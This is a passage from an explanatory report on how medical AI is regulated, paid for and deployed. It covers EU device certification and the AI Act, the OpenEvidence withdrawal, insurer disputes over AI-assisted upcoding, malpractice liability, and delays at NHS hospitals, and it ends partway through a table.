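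### How the EU approves a device

In the EU, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices apply to a notified body rather than to a central agency like the FDA. A notified body is a testing organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated for the work. The EU has about 50 of them for medical devices of every kind. The notified body audits the company's quality controls and reviews its evidence that the device works as claimed and does more good than harm. If it issues a certificate, the company can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

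The MDR sorts software mainly by how much harm a wrong decision could do:

| Class | Which software | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Medical software that fits none of the classes below | The manufacturer |
| IIa | Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | A notified body |
| IIb | As IIa, but a wrong decision could seriously damage health or lead to surgery | A notified body |
| III | As IIa, but a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm | A notified body |

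The stroke company's software would be in Class IIb or III, depending on how directly doctors act on its output. Before the MDR, much medical software was in Class I, so its makers certified it themselves. The MDR required many of them to use notified bodies that were already short of staff. In the European Commission's surveys, certification has commonly taken 13 to 18 months. The FDA's target for 510(k) clearance is much shorter, at 90 days, though it doesn't count some waiting time.

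The MDR also lacks the American exemption for decision-support software whose reasoning a doctor can check. A program that suggests drugs for a particular patient may need a notified body's certificate in the EU but no authorisation in the United States.

### One product under two laws

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers AI in every industry and places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI device counts as high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body to check it, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, so most AI devices will. For the stroke software, the two laws would overlap like this:

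| Subject | What the MDR requires | What the AI Act will add |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Clinical evidence that the software works | Training data that represent the intended patients, and a search for bias |
| Human oversight | A design and instructions that limit mistakes in use | Doctors who can understand the software's limits, override it and stay alert to automation bias |
| Documentation | A technical file | Details of how the company trained and tested the model |
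| Use in hospitals | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents | Automatic logs, and trained hospital staff to oversee the system |

Suppose a quarter of stroke patients are over 85, but few of the training scans come from people that old. The software's sensitivity is 92% for younger patients and 78% for the over-85s. Its overall sensitivity is 88.5% (0.75 × 92 + 0.25 × 78), which might satisfy a reviewer who saw only that figure. A careful notified body could find the gap under the MDR, but the AI Act requires the company to look for it.

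Notified bodies check the AI Act's requirements as part of their MDR review, so a company does not need a separate certificate for each law and can keep a single technical file. The extra cost comes from producing the additional evidence and finding a notified body qualified to judge it.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

The Commission's Digital Omnibus package also included amendments to the AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus. The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties for devices start 12 months after it confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, and no later than 2 August 2028, according to Osborne Clarke's *Medical devices, diagnostics and pharma win concessions in EU Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025). Lawmakers instead fixed the date at 2 August 2028, a year later than in the original AI Act.

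The European Parliament announced on 16 June 2026 that it had approved the law amending the AI Act (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the member states' governments adopted it on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). It was published on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force three days later (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

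Machinery makers got a much better deal than medical device makers. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* explains that the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply to them directly, and that the Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery law instead. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the Parliament wanted similar treatment for medical devices, but the governments insisted on keeping devices under both the AI Act and the medical device law. It attributes the industrial exemption to German pressure.

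Device makers got some relief. The Commission can now limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection, according to the final text from the Council of the EU. Until it does, both sets of duties apply. An AI feature that only adds convenience to a device no longer counts as high-risk, unless its failure would endanger someone. Testing organisations, known as notified bodies, can also apply once to be designated under both laws, which may ease the shortage of qualified ones.

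### The argument over keeping both laws

The industry's main complaint is duplication. MedTech Europe argues that the MDR is already rigorous and that the AI Act adds paperwork without raising standards. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that leaving the AI Act's direct regime saves a typical small machinery maker up to €600,000 in the first year, and objects that device makers will get no such saving. That figure is a trade association's upper estimate for a different industry, so it is weak evidence of what the stroke company would pay. MedTech Europe also overstates its case, because the MDR has no specific rule on whether training data represent the intended patients.

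The complaint about missing standards is stronger. A company that follows an official technical standard can presume it complies with the law. Without one, the stroke company has to guess how many scans from over-85s are enough, and its notified body may guess differently. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that work on the standards was behind schedule. MedTech Europe (2026) told the Commission in March that even August 2028 was unrealistic.

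Health Action International, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines and their safety, argues in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) for keeping medical devices under the AI Act. It says that copying the Act's safeguards into device law would make them depend on later legislation and standards, with no guarantee of when those would arrive or what they would cover. Hospitals would go on using the products in the meantime. The industry group MedTech Europe replies in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that the Parliament's plan kept every safeguard, including human oversight and data governance, and only moved the checks into the MDR review.

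Both sides therefore say they accept the safeguards. A single review under the MDR would address most of the industry's concerns. It would also address Health Action International's if the safeguards took effect the day the AI Act's duties lapsed.

The debate is now about revising the MDR. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would limit how far the AI Act applies to devices. It would also relax the classification of some devices and end compulsory recertification every five years, according to Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 to keep most of the proposal (RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). EU governments agreed their own position on 8 December, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*.

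None of this is law yet. The Parliament's lead negotiator, Oliver Schenk, expected talks with the governments to begin by early 2027, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026). TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies that earn money from independent checks, warns that reducing these checks and exempting products from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

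### OpenEvidence leaves Europe

OpenEvidence is an American chatbot that answers doctors' clinical questions from medical literature. It is free for doctors and earns money from advertising. According to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*, the company is valued at $12 billion and claims that 40% of US doctors use the chatbot on an average day.

OpenEvidence withdrew from the EU and the UK in April 2026. In its notice, reproduced in HLRnet's *OpenEvidence*, the company blamed "mounting regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems" and named the AI Act among other rules. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* (2026) also reports that the Act classifies the product as high-risk and that the company says it cannot realistically meet the resulting obligations, but neither claim appears in the notice.

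The rules in force at the end of April 2026 were these:

| Rule | Did it apply to OpenEvidence? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties for devices | No. They were due in August 2027, and lawmakers were already discussing a delay |
| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Only if the company had developed such a model itself |
| MDR | Yes, if the company intended the product to inform decisions about individual patients |
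| GDPR | Yes, if doctors typed in details that could identify a patient |
| UK device and data protection law | Yes, on broadly similar conditions |

The MDR is at least as likely to be an obstacle as the AI Act. A tool that only finds and summarises papers is probably not a medical device. If a doctor enters a patient's age, symptoms and test results and the tool recommends a treatment, it is probably a device in Class IIa or higher, which the company cannot legally sell without a certificate. In the United States, the same product might qualify for the decision-support exemption.

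But the MDR had applied for almost five years, so it does not explain why the company left in April. The uncertainty over the AI Act fits the timing better. According to MedTech Europe, negotiators failed to agree on the AI Omnibus on 28 April, the day the trade press reported the withdrawal. Some of the Act's other duties were due to start that August. The company may also have wanted to influence the talks, since it invited users in its notice to "make their voice heard".

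The AI Act cannot directly explain the withdrawal from the UK. Telehealth and Telecare Aware suggests that British guidance has followed the EU's approach, but British rules on medical software are in some ways looser. Commercial reasons could explain the withdrawal from both markets. Drug companies spend heavily to reach American doctors, and European doctors are probably worth less to advertisers. If certification cost €1 million and European users brought in €500,000, a company might leave even if the rules were clear and reasonable.

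At least one comparable product had already met the European requirements. Prof. Valmed, a German tool that uses a language model to answer doctors' questions from vetted medical sources, received a Class IIb certificate in 2025. The FDA had yet to authorise any generative device.

The OpenEvidence case shows that regulatory uncertainty can contribute to doctors losing a tool that many of their American colleagues use. It does not show how often this happens, because companies that stay do not announce that they are staying. It also does not show that patients were worse off, which depends on whether OpenEvidence improves care and what doctors used instead. If they turned to general chatbots that nobody has certified for medical use, the withdrawal may have made care less safe.

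### The British approach

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in the UK. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, based on the EU law that preceded the MDR, while Northern Ireland follows the MDR. Great Britain's device classes have the same names as the EU's, and "approved bodies" do the work of notified bodies. Much software that the MDR would put in Class IIa is still in Class I in Great Britain, so its makers can certify it themselves, though the MHRA has long planned to tighten these rules. Great Britain also accepts devices with an EU certificate, so the stroke company could sell there without a separate British assessment once it had its CE mark.

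British rules for ambient scribes are stricter than American practice. In 2025 NHS England told health organisations that scribes which summarise consultations probably count as medical devices and must be registered with the MHRA in at least Class I. This requirement is light because makers certify their own products, but NHS England found that some suppliers were not meeting it.

The MHRA set up the AI Airlock in 2024 as a regulatory sandbox, where companies and regulators test products together under supervision, to work out how to regulate products that fit the old rules badly. It took five products in its first round and seven in its second. One of the first five, SmartGuideline, uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from national guidelines, much as OpenEvidence answers them from journals. The Airlock examines problems such as how to detect invented answers and how to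 monitor a model after release. It does not authorise products and has taken only twelve, so its value depends on whether the MHRA turns the lessons into guidance that other companies can use.

In September 2025 the MHRA also launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new regulatory framework. Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist and medical AI researcher, chairs it. In its call for evidence, the commission asked whether the present rules are adequate, how to keep patients safe as products change after release, and how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, healthcare organisations and clinicians. The MHRA planned to use the recommendations, due in 2026, to write new rules, so companies have had to plan for Britain without knowing what those rules will be.

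### Are products reaching Americans first?

The best-known comparison found Europe ahead of the United States in approving medical AI, but it covers only 2015 to 2020. Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger counted 240 AI devices approved in Europe in that period and 222 in the United States. Of the 124 approved in both places, 80 were approved in Europe first. At that time, European makers of low-risk software could certify it themselves, but the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has since removed much of that advantage.

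The number of products has continued to grow under the MDR. Researchers in the Netherlands counted 100 AI products for radiology with a CE mark in 2020 and 173 in 2023. The share with any peer-reviewed evidence rose from 36% to 66%. Stricter rules may have contributed, but so may the extra time researchers had to study the products. Many of the 173 still held certificates under the old law, which the EU let them keep for several years, so the MDR's full effect may not have appeared yet.

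A newer comparison would be difficult because the FDA publishes a list of AI devices and the EU does not. The European device database does not reliably show which products use AI, and a certificate does not show whether any hospital has bought the product. Deutsches Ärzteblatt reports that critics of the MDR say the cost of recertification has driven specialised devices off the market, but their complaint is about devices in general, not AI in particular.

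The MDR has probably delayed some AI products and discouraged some small companies, though nobody has measured how many. It has not kept out the kind of product the stroke company wants to sell, since Brainomix's software has a CE mark.

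## Who pays for medical AI, and who pays when it errs?

Authorisation lets the stroke company sell its software, but it doesn't give a hospital a financial reason to buy it. The hospital pays for the licence, installation and training, while much of the gain can go to others. Suppose a small American hospital pays $25,000 a year for the software and sends five more patients a year to a specialist centre for thrombectomy. The small hospital loses five admissions, and the specialist centre earns five fees. If two of the patients avoid a severe disability, they and their families gain the most, and an insurer or the government saves the cost of years of nursing care. The specialist centre therefore has a better reason than the small hospital to pay for the small hospital's software.

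Public systems have the same problem in a milder form. An English hospital that prevents a disability may save money mainly for the local council, which funds much of the care people receive at home.

### What an ambient scribe costs and earns

Scribes are easier to sell because more of the gain stays with the buyer. Their prices vary widely. Vendors have advertised products for small practices at about $100 a month, and trade reports have put large health systems' contracts at around $2,500 a year per clinician. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) point out in *Policy brief* that the physicians' network Doximity gives its scribe away.

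Two studies estimated how much revenue an AI scribe brings in by comparing the change in clinicians' billing after they adopted one with the change among colleagues who had not. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues) followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres, including UCSF. The table compares their results with two possible licence prices.

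| Per clinician | UCSF | Five centres |
|---|---|---|
| Extra visits a week | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Extra billing a year, at Medicare rates | $3,044 | $2,008 |
| Left after a $1,200 licence | $1,844 | $808 |
| Left after a $2,500 licence | $544 | −$492 |

At the higher price, a scribe roughly breaks even or loses a little money. The five-centre estimate is also uncertain, ranging from about $1,000 to $3,000 a year. The UCSF figure assumes 52 working weeks, and with 46 it would be about $2,700. Neither figure subtracts the cost of the extra visits, such as nurses' time. However, private insurers usually pay more than Medicare.

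Some of the extra income comes from higher billing per visit. Medicare prices a doctor's services in relative value units, and Holmgren and colleagues found that adopters billed 1.81 more units a week and 0.04 more per visit. For a physician with 20 visits a week, the increase per visit would add 0.8 units, a little under half of the weekly increase.

The scribes also cut time in the EHR by 13.4 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. That is about 40 hours over 180 such days a year. At $150 an hour, it would be worth $6,000, far more than the licence. But the health system earns that money only if clinicians fill the time with paid work. The table already includes their extra visits, and the rest of the benefit goes to the clinicians.

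A health system that pays per clinician also pays for licences that people barely use. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits added about one visit a week, twice the average gain. Mass General Brigham, one of the five centres, says that only 32% of users used it that often. That figure includes 452 clinicians whose usage nobody measured, all counted as light users. Excluding them raises the share to 43%.

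### Four ways to pay for AI

Most hospitals pay for AI out of their general budgets. When American insurers contribute, how they pay affects which products companies find worth building.

| Method | How it works | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Billing code | The insurer pays each time a clinician uses the product | A distinct test on one patient |
| Temporary add-on | Medicare tops up the hospital's usual payment for two or three years | New, expensive products for inpatients |
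| Fixed fee per patient | An organisation receives one sum to cover a patient's care | Products that make care cheaper |
| Outcome payment | The provider earns the full fee only if enough patients improve | Cheap services with easily measured results |

A billing code suits software that checks eye photographs for signs of diabetic disease, which has had its own code since 2021, but is a poor fit for a sepsis model, because the model monitors every patient and usually finds nothing. Payment per use also gives a clinic little reason to stop using a product on patients who don't need it.

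In a 2023 study, Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues searched 11 billion American insurance claims for codes created specifically for medical AI. The claims ran from January 2018 to June 2023, by which time the FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices. Only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims. Other products may still have been in use, since the claims don't include use that a hospital pays for by subscription and doesn't bill to anyone. But the study does show that few companies had found a way to get insurers to pay for each use.

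Viz.ai's stroke software took the second route in 2020, when Medicare agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient. The add-on applied only if a patient's care cost more than the standard payment. Suppose a hospital pays $25,000 for its subscription. If it receives the maximum add-on for 20 patients, it gets back $20,800, and for 50 patients it gets $52,000. A per-patient add-on can overpay busy hospitals and still leave small ones with a loss. It also expires, and the hospital must then pay for the whole subscription itself.

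A fixed fee per patient solves part of the original problem, because an organisation that prevents a disability keeps some of the saving. But it can also reward paperwork, because private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme receive a larger fee for patients with more recorded diagnoses. As Dai and colleagues explain, a scribe that records an old condition can raise the insurer's income even if the patient's treatment stays the same. The doctor's employer benefits only if its contract gives it a share of the extra income.

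### Paying for results under ACCESS

ACCESS, the Medicare scheme that hosts the TEMPO pilot, began in July 2026 and will run for ten years. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, created it because payment had not kept up with care delivered through technology (CMS, 2025). According to Orrick's *CMS and FDA Announce Initiatives to Expand Access to Digital Health Technologies* (2025), a doctor who refers a patient can bill for reviewing progress and coordinating care. This gives family doctors some reason to cooperate.

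CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets maximum first-year fees for the scheme's four groups of conditions: $360 for early risk factors, $420 for established disease, and $180 each for chronic pain and for depression or anxiety. Medicare pays 80% and the patient owes the rest, though the provider may waive it.

For a patient with early risk factors, Medicare's share of the fee is $288. It pays $24 a month until it has paid half, and the other $144 after the year ends. To earn the full amount, the provider must meet every required target for at least half of its patients. Patients who drop out count as failures. Medicare can also reduce the fee if too many patients get substitute care elsewhere.

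Requiring patients to meet every target makes the threshold harder for the provider to reach. Many patients in this group have targets for both blood pressure and weight. If 70% meet each target, and the two are independent, only 49% meet both (0.7 × 0.7) and the provider misses the threshold. But a 15-point fall in blood pressure meets that target, and some patients would achieve it without the product.

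These fees favour automation. A provider treating depression gets at most $15 a month per patient, which buys a few minutes of a therapist's time. That is too little for a service built on regular human conversation, but it can cover software with one clinician supervising many patients. The first patients won't complete their year until July 2027, so nobody yet knows whether providers can meet the targets or stay in business on these fees.

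### Two bankruptcies and the European alternatives

Pear Therapeutics sold FDA-authorised prescription apps for addiction and insomnia, but insurers didn't have to pay for them. The apps were closer to structured courses of therapy than to modern AI, but they faced the same commercial problem. In 2022 Pear took in about $12.7 million, against operating costs of well over $100 million. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, and its chief executive blamed insurers' ability to refuse payment even for effective treatments.

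Babylon, a British company with an AI symptom checker and video appointments, reported about $1.1 billion in revenue for 2022 and a loss of roughly $220 million. Most of the revenue was fixed fees for American patients, and Babylon had to pay for much of those patients' care, so each new contract also brought large costs. The business could work only if its technology kept people healthier or out of hospital, and Babylon ran out of money in 2023 before achieving that on a large enough scale.

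Germany has dealt with Pear's problem by law. Since 2020 doctors there have been able to prescribe health apps from an official list, and the public insurers must pay for them. A company can list an app provisionally while it gathers evidence of benefit. It sets its own price for the first year and then negotiates with the insurers. This gives small companies early income, but insurers may spend a year paying a high price for an app that turns out not to work.

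The NHS mostly expects hospitals to buy AI from their own budgets, with national grants to get them started, as with the stroke software. In 2023 the government announced £21 million for AI that helps to read scans, such as chest X-rays. A grant covers the cost at first, but the hospital has to pay in later years. Even if the AI saves staff time, the hospital may have no spare cash to renew the licence, because it still employs the same staff.

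### The dispute over higher bills

American insurers say they are already paying for AI through inflated bills. Hospitals usually receive one payment for an inpatient stay, and its size depends on the recorded diagnoses. If adding a complication to the record moves a stay from a $10,000 group to a $13,000 group, the hospital earns $3,000 more for the same treatment. Claiming more than the patient's condition justifies is called "upcoding". But software that finds a real complication the doctor forgot to record has the same effect on the bill, so insurers and hospitals can disagree about why bills have risen.

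In March 2026, an insurers' study attributed $2.3 billion of extra spending over three years to AI-assisted coding (HFMA, *Payer study*, 2026). In September, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, estimated the cost to its own members at $942 million through 2025 (Emerson, *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*, 2026). One of its executives conceded that there might be "an element of correct coding" in the rise, but thought upcoding more likely (Muoio, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, 2026).

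The most striking example is anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. Fortune (2026) reports that at some hospitals the share of maternity patients with this diagnosis rose from 4% to 12.3% between 2022 and 2025, while blood transfusions barely increased. An audit of the hospital system with the steepest rise found that fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria.

That is good evidence of bad coding at one hospital system, though the insurers chose the worst case to audit. It is weaker evidence that AI was responsible. According to the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, the researchers looked at hospitals that had publicly disclosed using AI, or whose vendor had. Hospitals that buy such software may already have been trying harder to raise their income. The flat transfusion rate isn't decisive either, because doctors often treat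 mild anaemia with iron.

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the accusation unsubstantiated and points to an older and sicker population, which it says accounts for 19% of the growth in hospitals' expenses from 2019 to 2024. Ageing may explain part of the general rise, but it can't explain why anaemia tripled among new mothers. LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) reports that the companies that make the tools blame the billing system.

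The evidence on scribes is more modest. UCSF reported a 5.8% rise in its physicians' billing. A scribe vendor reported an 11% rise at a Virginia health system, along with 14% more diagnoses of the kind that raise Medicare Advantage fees. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether their physicians had delivered more care, recorded it more accurately or upcoded.

Insurers have begun to resist higher charges. In October 2025, Cigna started automatically lowering many claims for the two most expensive levels of office visit by one level, unless the notes clearly supported the higher charge. The consultancy PwC has advised insurers to check more claims before paying them, according to AJMC (2026). UCSF saw no increase in refused claims, but its data end in April 2025, before Cigna's policy began.

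Dai and colleagues call this a coding arms race. Suppose half of all hospitals buy software that raises their bills by 10%, so the average bill rises by 5%. Insurers respond by cutting their rates by about 5%, which returns total spending to its old level. Hospitals with the software now receive about 5% more than before, not counting its cost, and the others receive about 5% less. When the others buy the software too, insurers can cut rates again. Every hospital then has its original revenue but must also pay for the software.

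Until insurers catch up, employers, workers and taxpayers bear the cost. PwC expects medical costs in the employer market to rise 9% next year and names AI documentation tools as one of the largest causes, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026).

### Who is liable when the advice is wrong

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence must generally prove that the clinician's care fell below a reasonable professional standard and that this caused harm. Following the software is not a defence in itself, and rejecting it is not negligence in itself. The court asks what a reasonable clinician would have done with the same scan, the same patient and the same output. For the stroke software, the main cases would probably look like this:

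| What the software did | What the doctor did | The patient's case against the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged a blocked artery correctly | Dismissed the flag without checking the scan | Strong |
| Missed an obvious blockage | Relied on the software and never looked | Strong |
| Missed a subtle blockage | Looked carefully and missed it too | Weak |
| Raised a false flag | Sent the patient for a needless transfer | Weak, unless the transfer did harm |

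Even a clear mistake may not lead to compensation. Suppose prompt thrombectomy would have raised a patient's chance of a good recovery from 30% to 50%. Of 100 such patients who miss the procedure, 70 recover badly, and 20 of those would have recovered well with it. The probability that the mistake caused a given patient's disability is therefore 20/70, or 29%. An English court normally requires more than 50%, so the claim would fail. Some American states allow a claim for the lost chance itself, but elsewhere the patient and any carer bear the loss.

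A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees. It can also be negligent itself if it buys software without checking that the software suits its patients, fails to train staff, or ignores a known fault. In England the NHS pays damages through its own indemnity schemes, so its doctors rarely pay personally.

Developers are harder to sue, at least in the United States. A patient may have to show that the software's design was defective or its warnings inadequate, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product" at all. The developer can also argue that it warned the doctor, who made the final decision. However, the Supreme Court has held that full FDA premarket approval blocks many claims under state law, but that 510(k) clearance generally does not. Almost all AI devices come through the 510(k) route. There are few precedents. In a 2024 review of American litigation,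 Michelle Mello and Neel Guha found only 51 relevant decisions about physical injuries involving software of any kind.

Contracts often determine who is liable for an error when the law is unclear. A typical licence makes the clinician responsible for every decision and caps the developer's liability, perhaps at one year's fees. If the annual fee is $50,000 and a court awards a patient $3 million against the hospital, the hospital and its insurer can recover at most $50,000 from the developer. A large health system may be able to negotiate a better clause, but a rural hospital probably has to accept the standard one.

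### What mock jurors think

In a 2025 experiment with 1,334 American adults, Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues tested how AI affects blame. Each participant read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and was being sued. The table shows the share who thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
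|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Radiologists were blamed much more when they overruled a correct AI, but got little protection when the AI agreed with them. In the brain bleed case, people were more lenient if they learned how often the software raised false alarms, so hospitals have some reason to record their software's errors.

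Using AI doesn't necessarily make a radiologist more likely to lose in court, because the AI may also prevent mistakes. Suppose a radiologist would miss ten bleeds without AI, and every patient sues. With a 56.3% chance of losing each case, the radiologist would lose about 5.6. With AI, the radiologist catches six of the bleeds, wrongly overrules the software on two, and misses two that the software also misses. If the chance of losing is 72.9% for each overruled flag and 50% for each shared miss, the expected number of lost cases falls to about 2.5. But if the radiologist catches only one bleed with the AI's help, overrules it on six and misses three along with it, the number rises to about 5.9. AI increases the risk mainly for radiologists who routinely disregard it.

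In an earlier experiment, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor's choice of drug dose. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting AI advice that matched standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended something unusual, doctors gained no similar advantage by rejecting its advice. In both experiments, people read a short description and answered individually, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury.

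### Should developers take more responsibility?

In October 2026, provider groups asked the FDA to hold developers accountable for generative devices. Soon afterwards, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a brief that gave doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argued doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they have so little control over how others develop and install it.

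In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce draws on the views of device makers, model developers and health systems to argue that when the FDA rates a product's risk, it should give more weight to whether a person checks the output and how qualified that person is. This is a sensible way to assess danger, but it would also let a developer qualify for lighter requirements by having a doctor approve the output, and the doctor would then be the obvious person to sue.

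The arrangement is fair only if the doctor is able to check the AI's output. A doctor who must approve 60 AI-drafted prescriptions in an hour has one minute for each, and may not be able to see why the software chose a particular dose. Developers should be liable for faults that a competent user could not reasonably detect, and hospitals for workloads that make checking impossible. The FDA cannot impose this division of liability by itself, because it regulates products and courts award damages. It could require developers to disclose error rates and monitor their products, which would give injured patients better evidence.

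The EU has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A patient must prove that the product was defective and caused harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient's case is plausible. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of an underlying language model. A company cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract.

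The directive does not cover claims that a doctor or hospital was negligent, which national law still governs. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims involving AI easier, but abandoned it in 2025. In Great Britain, the main product liability statute dates from 1987, and it is unclear whether it covers software supplied without a physical product.

### Has fear of liability slowed adoption?

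Doctors regularly say they worry about liability, and in AMA surveys large majorities have said that protection from liability for AI errors would matter to their willingness to use it. But the AMA also found that the share of doctors using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024 with no comparable change in the law, so worry about liability may have slowed adoption but didn't prevent it.

AI scribes and billing tools have spread fastest. Their lower risk of a malpractice claim, compared with software that diagnoses or prescribes, could explain this, but so could their clearer financial return.

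A better test would compare adoption of medical AI at similar hospitals in American states with and without caps on malpractice damages, or before and after a state changes its law. Nobody appears to have published such a study. England offers a rough comparison, because NHS doctors risk little of their own money. Yet clinicians at the 26 English hospitals used the stroke software for only about half of stroke patients, so protecting doctors from damages doesn't guarantee that they will use the software their hospital has bought.

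## Why does a purchased system take so long to come into use?

After a hospital signs a contract for an AI system, its staff must approve the system, connect it to their other software, test it and learn to use it. When NHS England paid for chest X-ray software in 2023, it allowed one month for this work. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, found that the work took two to nine months at the hospitals they followed most closely.

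### From contract to routine use

For an imaging product such as the stroke software, the steps usually look like this, though they often overlap:

| Step | Who does it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety review | The hospital's IT security, data protection and clinical safety staff, using the supplier's documents | Committees meet rarely, and each hospital wants its own forms |
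| Connection to the imaging system or EHR | Hospital IT staff, the supplier, and the maker of the other system | Results arrive late, or where nobody looks |
| Testing on local patients | Senior clinicians and the supplier | The hospital has too few positive cases, or nobody has time to check the results |
| Setting the threshold | Senior clinicians, with the supplier's advice | The software raises too many false alarms or misses too many cases |
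| Training | The supplier trains a few "super users", who train their colleagues | Staff cannot get away from their clinical work |
| Monitoring for decline | Data analysts and a senior clinician | The necessary data sit in separate systems that nobody has linked |

A small fault in the connection can make a good model nearly useless. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* describes an emergency department where an AI tool's fracture findings appeared about eight minutes late on average, and doctors had to close and reopen the image to see them. By then a doctor might already have made a decision or asked a senior colleague.

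Hospitals can test a product on old scans first and then on new ones, without acting on its output. The results can be much worse than the supplier's. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals were already using, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They got an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Local staff may also need to change the system's threshold for flagging a case. At a public clinic in Singapore, the team running a chest X-ray product lowered its threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 so that it would miss fewer abnormal scans, according to *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*.

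The best threshold for flagging X-rays depends partly on how much follow-up work a hospital can handle. Suppose 10 of 1,000 chest X-rays show cancer. At a low threshold, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the software flags nine of the cancers and 198 X-rays without cancer. At a higher threshold, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 92%, it flags eight cancers and 79 X-rays without cancer. A hospital with a long queue for CT scans might choose the higher threshold and accept that one more cancer will get no priority. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, expected English hospitals to adjust their thresholds for this reason in the early months. These adjustments make it harder to compare results before and after installation.

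Trainers try to teach staff shortly before the software goes live, so that staff don't forget what they learned. Some NHS staff Ramsay and colleagues interviewed still lacked confidence after the training and wanted to practise on cases. One hospital could not restrict the AI results to trained staff, so it kept a log of who had completed the course. Its staff recognised that a log would be much harder to maintain in an emergency department, where more people use the imaging system and staff change more often.

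Many hospitals therefore start with one group of patients. The Royal Surrey County Hospital introduced its chest X-ray software for family doctors' patients in September 2024 and for emergency department patients in March 2025, according to the Society of Radiographers' *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*.

Someone then has to keep checking the model's accuracy. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that in 2024 only 53.3% of American hospitals with predictive AI monitored most or all of their models after installation. The hospitals that did the most testing and monitoring were more likely to be planning to use generative AI within a year than to be using it already. Some of the delay may therefore be the time needed to check models properly.

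### England's £21 million test

The best evidence on these delays comes from the AI Diagnostic Fund, through which NHS England provided £21 million for software that reads chest X-rays and CT scans. The money went to 12 imaging networks (regional groups of hospitals) covering 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, each of which runs one or more hospitals. Ramsay and colleagues studied ten of the networks, conducting 51 interviews, observing 57 meetings and other activities, and reading 166 documents.

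NHS England launched the fund in July 2023 and expected hospitals to start using the software that December. The first trusts started in spring 2024. By November 2024, 42 of the 66 trusts (64%) were not yet using it. By June 2025, 18 months after the planned start, 23 (35%) still were not. The typical trust therefore waited between 16 and 23 months from the launch of the fund.

The dates for the three networks that the researchers studied in depth show that much of the delay came before anyone had signed a contract:

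| | Contract signed | Software in use | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | November 2023 | December 2023 | 1 |
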